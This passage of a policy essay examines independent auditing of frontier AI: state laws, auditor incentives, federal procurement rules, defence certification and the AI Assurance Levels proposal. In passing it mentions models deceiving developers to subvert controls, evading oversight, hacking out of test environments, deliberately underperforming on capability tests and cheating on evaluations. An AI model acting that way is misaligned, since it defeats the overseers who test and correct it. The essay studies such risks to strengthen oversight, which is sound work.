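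Suppose a developer's framework requires a biology test of 60 questions, treats a score of 80% as a warning sign, and has a safety committee review the result. The model answers 38 questions correctly and declines to answer 16. Staff record a score of 63%, the committee reviews it, and the developer publishes an accurate summary. An auditor could find that the developer followed its framework and that its internal controls worked.

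If the model knew the answers to the 16 questions it declined, its score would have been 90%, well above the 80% warning level. OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's refusals both as correct and as incorrect, but the developer in the example did not, and its framework did not require it to. To find the problem, the auditor would have to read the model's individual answers. The auditor would also need a biologist to judge whether 60 multiple-choice questions were a suitable test and whether 80% was the right warning level.

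An Illinois audit would be more useful for examining the conduct at issue in the California lawsuit. A framework must describe how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If a company promised constant monitoring of its tests, an auditor could ask who was watching, what alerts they received and how they responded. This could establish whether the promised monitoring took place, but not that the test environment could contain a model as skilled at hacking as Astra.

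Incident reports may not reveal what an audit misses. Under the Act, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or the very large losses in the definition of catastrophic risk. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls also counts, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many losses of control during testing could fall outside these definitions, and the attorney general would then have to learn of them another way.

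### California's verifiers and registered auditors

California has two new laws on independent checks of AI systems. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills and then ordered state agencies to implement them faster.

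Auditors covered by AB 1405 must register, but developers do not have to hire one. Using a verification organisation is also voluntary. The state can use registration to enforce rules on conflicts of interest, and customers can check that an auditor has accepted those rules, but they cannot tell from registration how deep a particular audit was.

SB 813 resembles the proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Governments would set required outcomes and license private regulators, and companies would choose which regulator to use. The private regulators can compete to find better methods and can hire experts whom a state agency could not afford. They may also compete by being lenient, so the government has to check their work and withdraw licences from those that miss the required outcomes.

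A voluntary scheme also has to give developers a reason to join. Early versions of SB 813 would have given developers of certified models some protection against injury claims. The governor's description of the enacted law mentions assessments but no such protection. Legal protection would attract more developers, but it would also make a certificate valuable even if the review behind it was shallow, and people injured because of a certifier's mistake could go uncompensated. Without that protection, developers with the strongest evidence have the most to gain from volunteering, and those with weak evidence can stay away.

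California proposed a compulsory audit system on 18 November, two days after it sued OpenAI. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The agency recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends licensing auditors and raises the possibility that the state would assign them to developers.

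The proposal differs from the existing laws mainly in what it would make compulsory:

| Measure | Is outside review compulsory? | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | Nothing, unless the developer chooses to use outside evaluators |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, every year from 2028 | Compliance with Section 10, and internal controls |
| SB 813 (California) | No | Safety and risk of AI systems and models |
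| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors must register | Compliance with state law |
| November 2026 proposal (California) | Yes | Safety at all stages from training to deployment |

Under state standards, developers could no longer set the terms of their own audits, so they would lose the incentive to write vague frameworks. Verification during training would cover experimental models such as those behind the Hugging Face attack. The report also recommends giving the state authority to order an emergency shutdown, so an alarming finding could lead to immediate action, which an embedded assessor's findings cannot compel.

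The standards will be difficult to write because one that specifies a particular test may soon be out of date, while one that asks for "adequate" testing would be as vague as company frameworks. A state could instead require developers to show that they had tried to elicit dangerous abilities, counted refusals both ways and kept every log, whatever test they used. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

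### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor whom the developer selects has a reason to be lenient even when the fee for the current audit is fixed, because a critical report might cost it the next contract. Let V be the value of future work for the developer, and r the amount by which a critical report reduces the auditor's chance of getting it. Let c be the chance that someone discovers a falsely favourable report, and P what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if

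c × P > r × V

Illinois prohibits fees that depend on the result but does not change r, since the developer can hire a different auditor the following year. Nobody routinely repeats an auditor's work, so c may also be small. If the state assigned auditors, r would fall almost to zero. If it also had a second team re-check some reports, c would rise.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested these changes in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to submit an environmental audit each year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years on the experiment, which included 473 factories.

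About half of the factories were randomly placed under a new system, and the rest stayed under the old one. In the new system, auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot, from their chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. The factories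 also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt an audit, but it does not isolate the effect of assignment, because the factories under the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A state that assigned auditors but never checked their work might see a much smaller improvement.

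The comparison with AI is also imperfect because a chimney's pollution can be measured, so a second team can check whether the first reported it truthfully. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, and a second honest team would face the same choice. Better incentives would discourage an AI auditor from hiding a bad result, but they would not help the auditor decide which result was right.

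Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while only a few companies train frontier models and few organisations can test them well. If three auditors were qualified and one already worked for the developer, the state would have only two to choose from. Random assignment might also send a team with no biologists to review a claim about biological weapons. Developers can also legitimately object that an auditor who moves between competitors may carry secrets from one to another.

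A state could still use parts of the design. A regulator could choose among auditors qualified for the particular risk, and let the developer object to one only because of a conflict of interest or a security problem. Illinois already divides the cost of administering its Act among large developers. It could collect audit fees the same way, and pay a second team to re-analyse one important result from each audit. The public agency choosing auditors would need enough expertise to choose well, and would have to disclose its reasons so that politicians could not quietly favour a firm.

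### Objections to state mandates

Levi and colleagues warn that Illinois has added to a patchwork of state laws. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while Illinois and California set it at 50. If more states write their own audit rules, a developer could have to pay several auditors to examine the same model. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

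So far, the state laws differ less than their number suggests. Illinois, California and New York use the same computing threshold and the same revenue threshold for large developers, and Latham & Watkins finds no counterpart to the Illinois audit in the other two states. One audit report could serve several states if they accepted each other's auditors. Illinois also accepts compliance with an equivalent federal law, but the federal measure must require independent audits, so the voluntary White House Accord would probably not qualify. In the Daily Herald, Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but have been unwilling to. Developers have a good case for a single national rule, but it is a weaker argument for requiring no audits until that rule exists.

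For companies of this size, expert time is scarcer than money. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer covered, and a much smaller share for the others. But people who could test a model for dangerous abilities might spend months confirming that a developer published its documents on schedule. Auditors could reduce this waste by leaving routine checks to general staff and assigning the specialists to the evaluation evidence.

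That would also help with the most serious objection, that audits may become box-ticking. A developer could call itself independently audited, and the public might assume that someone had confirmed its models were safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. That is accurate for internal controls, but whether it is accurate for test results depends on how much each auditor chooses to check.

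A compliance audit is still useful because it can catch a developer that skipped a promised test or overruled its own safety committee, and the threat of discovery may deter others. It would be more useful if Illinois required each auditor to select at least one claim that a model had not crossed a capability threshold, re-analyse the raw data behind it and state whether the evidence supported the claim. In the biology example, this auditor would read the model's answers and find the 16 refusals.

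## Suppliers' evidence in government procurement

A government agency that buys an AI system can demand evidence without a law like the one in Illinois. It can require the evidence in the contract, test the system on its own cases, and refuse to buy if the results are poor. A regulator can usually demand only what the law allows, and must accept any product that meets the legal standard. The agency's review is second-party because the agency is the customer.

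A buyer's position also has weaknesses. An agency that needs a system urgently may settle for thin evidence, and suppliers may not bid for a contract that requires burdensome tests. Buyers also do not always use their right to test. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's sepsis model before outside researchers validated it. When an agency's system wrongly flags someone for benefit fraud, most of the harm falls on that person, who did not choose the supplier and cannot claim the benefit elsewhere.

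### What 95% accuracy can hide

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. A supplier offers a model that flags suspicious claims and reports that it is 95% accurate. A program that never flagged any claims would be 99% accurate, because 99% of claims are honest. If the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, it will flag 950 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims. It will also flag 5% of the 99,000 honest ones, which is 4,950. Only 950 of its 5,900 flags, or about 16%, will be correct.

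Accuracy depends on the mix of claims in the test:

accuracy = sensitivity × π + specificity × (1 − π)

Here π is the share of test claims that are fraudulent. A supplier might use a test set in which half the claims are fraudulent, because a realistic set would contain very few frauds. All three of these models would then be 95% accurate, but they would perform very differently on the agency's 100,000 claims:

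| Sensitivity | Specificity | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 990 | 8,910 | 10% |
| 95% | 95% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 91% | 99% | 910 | 990 | 48% |

A reviewer should ask how many test claims were fraudulent, and how many of the fraudulent and legitimate claims the model flagged. Anyone can then recalculate the results for the agency's own fraud rate. The number of frauds also limits the precision of the results. A test set of 2,000 claims with a realistic fraud rate would contain only 20 frauds, and a model that caught 19 of them could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%.

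The reviewer also needs to know how the supplier decided which claims were fraudulent. If the supplier relied on caseworkers' suspicions, the model may have learned to copy them. If it treated every uninvestigated claim as honest, the model would be marked wrong for flagging frauds that investigators had missed. Some claimants misreport their hours by mistake, and a supplier that labelled these errors as fraud would have trained the model to flag people who did not intend to cheat.

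Some inputs might give away the answer, as antibiotic orders could in Epic's first sepsis model. In a model for detecting benefit fraud, a field showing that an investigator had requested more documents could reveal which past claims were suspected, but it would be empty for a new claim. Claims from one criminal ring might also appear in both the training and test data, so the model might recognise a bank account instead of detecting a new scheme. The reviewer should ask when and where the supplier collected the claims, since fraudsters change their methods and another state's benefit rules may differ. The reviewer should also check results for separate groups. For example, a model might treat a shared address as a sign of fraud, though residents of a homeless shelter share one for innocent reasons.

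The agency could answer some of these questions by running the model on new claims without showing caseworkers the flags, then investigating random samples. Checking 300 flagged claims would give the share of correct flags to within about four percentage points. Missed frauds are much harder to count. If investigators checked 1,000 unflagged claims and found no fraud, the fraud rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule, or about 280 missed frauds among the 94,100 unflagged claims. The model's sensitivity could then be as low as 77%. Adding known frauds from earlier years would help, but these would include only frauds that someone had detected.

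### What a supplier must provide

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), covers purchases. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts they renew after that. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

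Before choosing a supplier, an agency must test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must also let the agency evaluate the system regularly once it is in use. For its independent evaluations, the agency must use data that it has defined itself. This data should be as similar as possible to the data the system will process, and the supplier should not have access to it. An agency buying the fraud model would test it on its own recent claims at their real fraud rate, which would expose the problem with a test set in which half the claims are fraudulent.

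The supplier must give the agency enough access and time to run its tests. The agency may let the supplier run the tests instead, but OMB then expects close monitoring and results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must describe the supplier's testing procedures and cannot stop the agency from sharing the procedures or results internally. These terms would support a fairly deep review, including re-analysis and repeat tests, but they do not entitle claimants or outside researchers to see the evidence.

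M-25-21, the companion memorandum on how agencies use AI, allows an agency that cannot obtain the model, source code or data to send its evaluation data to the supplier and receive the results. This is in some tension with the rule on test data, because the supplier would see the test. An agency could reduce this problem by sending the claims without the correct answers, scoring the results itself and never using the same claims again.

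Contracts for large language models, which generate text, may include a further clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies if the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase and handles government data directly. The clause probably wouldn't cover a fraud model that only calculates a score from a claimant's records.

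The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, bias and safety, and to suspend its use at any time. The supplier must notify the government within seven days of a material change that makes the model less accurate or more biased, or weakens its safeguards. This partly addresses the problem that banks face when a supplier changes a model without changing the contract. But notification depends on the supplier recognising that the change made the model worse, so the agency still needs to repeat its own tests.

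MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that a system that retrieves documents or acts in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. A reviewer could use this summary to see which documents the system consulted before it gave a wrong answer. The summary does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact

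OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they meet the principal-basis test, including detecting fraud in government services, screening job applicants, identifying criminal suspects and diagnosing patients. These rules do not bind the intelligence agencies.

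Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible harms. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, when appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet these requirements.

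An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reverse that decision, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The agency that wants the system decides how much scrutiny the system needs, as Boeing did when it rated MCAS.

Much therefore depends on the words "principal basis", which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, interpreted for hiring in August 2026. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that OPM generally does not consider AI that summarises or helps evaluate applications to be high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If the official approves the AI's output without checking the record, the use is high-impact.

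This distinction is sensible, and it rightly rejects the idea that any human signature makes a system safe, but it is hard to apply when there are many applications. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50 applications. The official has independently reviewed those 50, but the program has in effect rejected the other 950. Under OPM's reasoning, the agency should treat the ranking as high-impact, though a manager who thought only about the 50 might conclude otherwise.

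An agency would make a similar mistake with the fraud model if it stopped payment on flagged claims during the investigation but classified the use by the caseworker's final decision. The flag alone would cause 4,950 honest people to lose income, so the agency should classify the use by the effect of the flag, however carefully caseworkers check the claims later.

### Review and waivers inside the agency

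The impact assessment must include the findings of an independent reviewer within the agency who was not involved in developing the system. The reviewer looks for gaps, and the comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB does not require the reviewer to come from another department, and the official can accept the risk despite the reviewer's objections.

This is close to the lowest level of independence in IEC 61508, and the same level applies to both loan decisions and traffic control systems. The wording also works poorly for purchased systems, because the supplier's staff develop them and almost everyone at the agency was uninvolved, including the manager who selected the supplier. An agency should exclude that manager as well, since someone who recommended a purchase has a reason to defend it. The reviewer should also see the detailed test results, because an impact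 assessment could repeat the 95% figure accurately and still mislead.

Only the agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The officer must determine in writing that meeting a requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary. Outsiders can use the summary to challenge a waiver, but the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

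Pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they are limited in scale and duration. The memorandum sets no maximum for either. A pilot of the fraud model on a tenth of the agency's claims would wrongly flag about 495 people in a year. The agency would have to let people opt out when possible, but few fraud investigators would let suspects do so.

MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, after documenting the reasons. The directive still prohibits basing decisions such as arrests and benefit denials solely on AI output, but the officer could waive that prohibition unless a law or government-wide policy also forbids the use. The new power does not exempt the officer from the conditions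 that M-25-21 places on waivers.

### The Pentagon's certification of contractors

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) assesses how well companies protect the unclassified defence information they handle. The more sensitive the information, the more independent the reviewer. CMMC does not test whether the companies' products work.

| Level | Information the company holds | Security requirements | Assessor |
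|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information not intended for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, such as some technical drawings | 110 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information in the most sensitive programmes | 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

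The Pentagon designed CMMC after years of relying on contractors to report their own compliance, which some had done falsely. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle a case of this kind. The company had reported a score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110, for its compliance with the 110 requirements now used at Level 2. A consultant later calculated the score as −142, a difference that an outside assessor would probably have noticed. The company took almost a year to correct its report.

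Phase I of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase II would have made outside assessments compulsory for many Level 2 contracts a year later, but the Pentagon suspended it on 13 July 2026 and started a 60-day review. *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) attributes the suspension to the burden on small contractors. On 3 September, the Pentagon ordered contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from current contracts and solicitations. Companies must still protect the information CMMC covers, and Alspach (2026) notes in *CMMC* that the Pentagon can still require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.

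MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small company $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups of companies are similar, removing the outside assessor would save only about a third of the cost, and the Pentagon would have less reason to trust the result.

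Assessors were also scarce. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were only about 100 and that experts thought the scheme needed thousands. Governments that require outside reviews of AI could face a similar shortage. If a requirement takes effect before there are enough reviewers, companies face long queues and high fees, and politicians come under pressure to drop the requirement.

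The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a different objection, that compliance is not the same as security because an assessment records only one moment. She is right that a company can pass and then neglect its defences. But a self-assessment has the same limit, and it is done by the company's own staff. Her objection is a stronger argument for monitoring between assessments than for removing the outside assessor.

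Some contractors still wanted outside assessments after the suspension. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey in which 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. Redspin, which ran the survey, employs CMMC assessors and benefits from demand for them. Prime contractors, which hire other companies to do part of their work, can also keep the requirement in their subcontracts. Only 23.3% of those surveyed said they were relaxing it for their subcontractors.

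The Pentagon could make better use of its few assessors by sending them to the companies with the most sensitive information and to a random sample of the rest. San Francisco Circuits' *CMMC Phase II Is Suspended — But Certification Still Matters* (2026), a contractor's press release, states that some government-led assessments will continue during the suspension. If the Pentagon chose some of the companies for these assessments at random, as the Gujarat economists did for their repeat measurements, it could estimate how many of the other companies' scores were false.

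## The AI Assurance Levels proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can trust an audit's conclusions. Outside reviews of AI developers have carried no such label, so "independently audited" could mean three weeks of testing or a year of work inside the company. The Pentagon, by comparison, can tell from a contractor's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) level who assessed the company's security.

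The paper appeared in January and has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the institute as a nonprofit think tank working out how to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain work if the proposal succeeds.

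As the proposal describes it, users, insurers and governments must either believe what AI companies say about safety or rely on outsiders who have too little access. Publishing more would help only partly, because some details are legitimately secret and others take an expert to interpret. Investors have a similar problem with company accounts, and financial auditors help by examining confidential records and publishing a conclusion.

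Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. The evaluation against standards matters because a developer's own claims, like the frameworks Illinois requires, may be too vague to be worth verifying.

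### One claim at four levels

Higher levels require more time, more access and stricter independence. The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain:

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Safeguards for independence | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | Already feasible |
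| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods; no heavy dependence on one client | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several auditors; someone other than the developer pays | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Independently selected teams; probably government involvement | Possibly late 2027 |

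If a developer claims that its new model gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, it has to specify whom the model might help and how much help would be meaningful before anyone can audit the claim. It should also describe its tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, so that readers can see what the tests measure, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions. Such a report gives an auditor a list of things to check, but it is still written by the developer.

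At AAL-1, a small team tests one system through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. The team can try several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It also interviews a few key staff and receives an organisation chart, an overview of the safeguards and written statements from the company.

To check the biological claim, the team would run its own private tests and spend a limited time trying to provoke dangerous answers. It could report that it found no evidence of meaningful help in three weeks, but it might miss an ability that only skilled elicitation would reveal. It would also have to trust the company on matters such as whether staff had removed papers on dangerous viruses from the training data.

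AAL-2 auditors gather most of the evidence themselves. They can remove every safeguard, and they can see some of the model's internal activity and samples of its training and test logs. They also read the developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, and interview staff in several departments.

These auditors would rerun some of the developer's biology tests and read the logs for refusals that had lowered the scores. They would investigate whether the model had deliberately underperformed, and could hire a biologist to judge whether the tests were hard enough. They would use records of the release decision to check whether managers had followed their own rules. They would also compare the statistical signatures of the tested model and the one on sale to check that they were the same version.

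But AAL-2 relies on samples. If the developer ran 30 tests and misreported three, an auditor who reran six at random would miss all three with probability

(24 × 23 × 22) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 0.50

Auditors at AAL-2 could therefore expose a habit of selecting favourable results but overlook a few false results. They could also miss a secret training run, because they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

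At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision in the company. They have every model's parameters, the training data and continuous access to internal messages about safety. They review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring software alerts them to changes that could invalidate an earlier finding.

The auditors could then extend their investigation of the biological claim to models the developer never released. An internal version might lack the public model's safeguards, or staff might have given one customer a version with weaker filters. The auditors could also search the training data for dangerous material and find out whether a company biologist had objected to the claim. If an engineer loosened a filter a month later, the auditors should notice. They could still be fooled if someone had compromised the monitoring software or tampered with the chips, or if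 several parties had conspired to deceive them.

AAL-4 auditors assume the company will cheat whenever it can. They use logs that reveal tampering, inspect data centres at short notice and take apart sample chips. Employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. These methods could show that nobody had secretly trained a copy of the model to help with weapons. An entirely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat them.

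Giving auditors more access does not make a poor test valid. If multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory, an AAL-4 audit could prove that the developer reported its score honestly and still not settle the claim about weapons. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and confirm that each test measures what it is supposed to measure. But the auditors would still need an experiment that could answer the question, which none of the levels provides.

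### Verification between rivals

An AAL-3 audit would probably satisfy a regulator that can punish a company for lying, but it would not satisfy someone who expected the company to take every opportunity to deceive. Rival states may see each other this way. If the United States and China agreed to limit a dangerous kind of training, each might fear that the other would continue in secret, and that fear would give both a reason to break the agreement. AAL-4, the proposal's "treaty-grade" standard, is designed for such cases.

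They doubt that competing governments would give each other's inspectors enough access, so they suggest independent auditors as intermediaries. Even then, the evidence that proves compliance may be secret, a problem arms control negotiators have also had with weapons. A zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to prove a statement about private data without revealing the data, might help. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, might also help. A data centre could use one to report that it was still running only an audited model, without giving outsiders a way to send commands back.

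Auditors at this level also need a nearly complete account of how a company uses its computers. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips and its auditors can account for 99% of their working time. The missing 1% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running for a year. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

That exceeds the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Adapting an existing model for a dangerous purpose could take far less, so tracking computing power would not be enough by itself.

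### The recommendation and current practice

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This group could include, for example, any company that had produced a system within the previous year that was within three months of the state of the art.

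Their reasons are mostly practical. AAL-1 matched best practice at the time, and they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. Audits that give greater confidence also cost more and expose more secrets, so they are not worthwhile for every system. They expect some future systems to warrant the highest levels but do not specify which.

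As with the Illinois audits, a shortage of experts is a bigger obstacle to AAL-2 than cost. The authors estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

The proposal's survey of the field found that in December 2025 most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Even those with early access often had only days or weeks, under confidential contracts. Some companies updated a model during an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, or substituted a weaker model without notice when their servers were overloaded. The proposal counts METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

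By the same criteria, METR's arrangement at Anthropic provides much of the access of AAL-2, but its exclusions and small team keep it short of AAL-3. OpenAI's pilot gives assessors months of access, as AAL-2 does, but covers narrower subjects. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that embedded auditors with employee-level access could begin continuous monitoring before more advanced technology is ready.

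### Objections and replies

An AAL indicates how confident an auditor is in the audit's conclusions, whereas a safety integrity level specifies how reliable a safety function must be. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards were terrible, yet the level is easy to mistake for a safety rating. The proposal deliberately separates confidence from safety, and it calls for each audit report to state its scope, level, conclusions and reservations. That should prevent confusion among people who read the report, but a company could still advertise its level and leave out the findings.

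Separating confidence from danger also leaves open how much confidence a particular danger requires. Let q be the probability before the audit that the developer's claim is false, and d the probability that the audit would reveal this. If the audit finds nothing wrong, the probability that the claim is false falls to

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 10% and d is 90%, the remaining probability that the claim is false is about 1.1%. This might be acceptable for a claim that a coding assistant rarely deletes files, but it is high for a claim about biological weapons. To reach the 0.1% break-even point from the earlier safeguards example, the audit would need to detect more than 99% of false claims.

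Brundage and colleagues accept that more serious risks justify higher levels, but their descriptions of the levels do not include a value for d. Researchers could estimate it by planting faults in a test system and counting how many the auditors find. Brundage and colleagues propose a related check, which is to have a second auditor with the same access repeat the work.

The higher levels also depend on technology that is not ready. An employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and auditors would struggle to prove that nobody had. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing confidential information, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. According to the proposal, AAL-3 was at least very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 was infeasible. It recommends that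 governments, philanthropists and companies fund research, and that leading developers start pilots with simpler measures such as background checks on auditors and rewards for whistleblowers.

This is a sensible research plan, but a law that required AAL-3 now would probably produce weaker audits labelled AAL-3. Governments could require the access that audits need sooner than they could require the technology. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, described a draft EU act in April that would let the Commission's evaluations use model weights, hosting infrastructure and every kind of access the developer's own employees have. The group welcomed this because testing through an API alone can miss some systemic risks.

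Auditors who examine a whole company may also pay too little attention to the release of one dangerous model. Brundage and colleagues defend the wide scope as a guard against abstraction errors, which are correct findings about one part of a company that mislead people about the whole. An auditor might approve a public chatbot while an internal version had broader permissions, or approve the API's security while thieves could reach the model's parameters through a training server. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, since an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed the models involved.

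To keep attention on individual decisions, the proposal sets different schedules for different kinds of evidence. Auditors would assess slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents when they occur, and use software to monitor settings that can change at any time. This answers the objection only if auditors are already in place. An AAL-2 team that started work after OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra might still have been negotiating access when the model went on sale.

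### Other standards for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, began in December 2025. Its founding members include METR, SecureBio, RAND, Transluce and AVERI. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced that the group would release a standard for independent evaluations at its launch event. According to Brundage and colleagues, this standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on results and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. It also covers limits on their access and on what they may publish.

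AEF-1 covers the terms on which an evaluator works, while an AAL describes how much confidence the work can support. An audit at any AAL could meet AEF-1, and so could a shallow test if the evaluator was open about its limits. SecureBio applies its own principles, which expand on AEF-1, to all its model assessments. It assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and its work is directly relevant to the biological claim.

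The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate". The choice of assessment depends partly on how close a model is to a capability threshold. This bases scrutiny on danger more directly than the AALs do, but the developer usually judges how close the model is, much as Boeing rated the hazard of its own MCAS system.

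Government institutes have focused on making evaluations comparable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, published a best-practice document for third-party evaluators in July. UK AISI describes it as the network's first guidance of this kind. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge a test's quality and, where feasible, repeat it.

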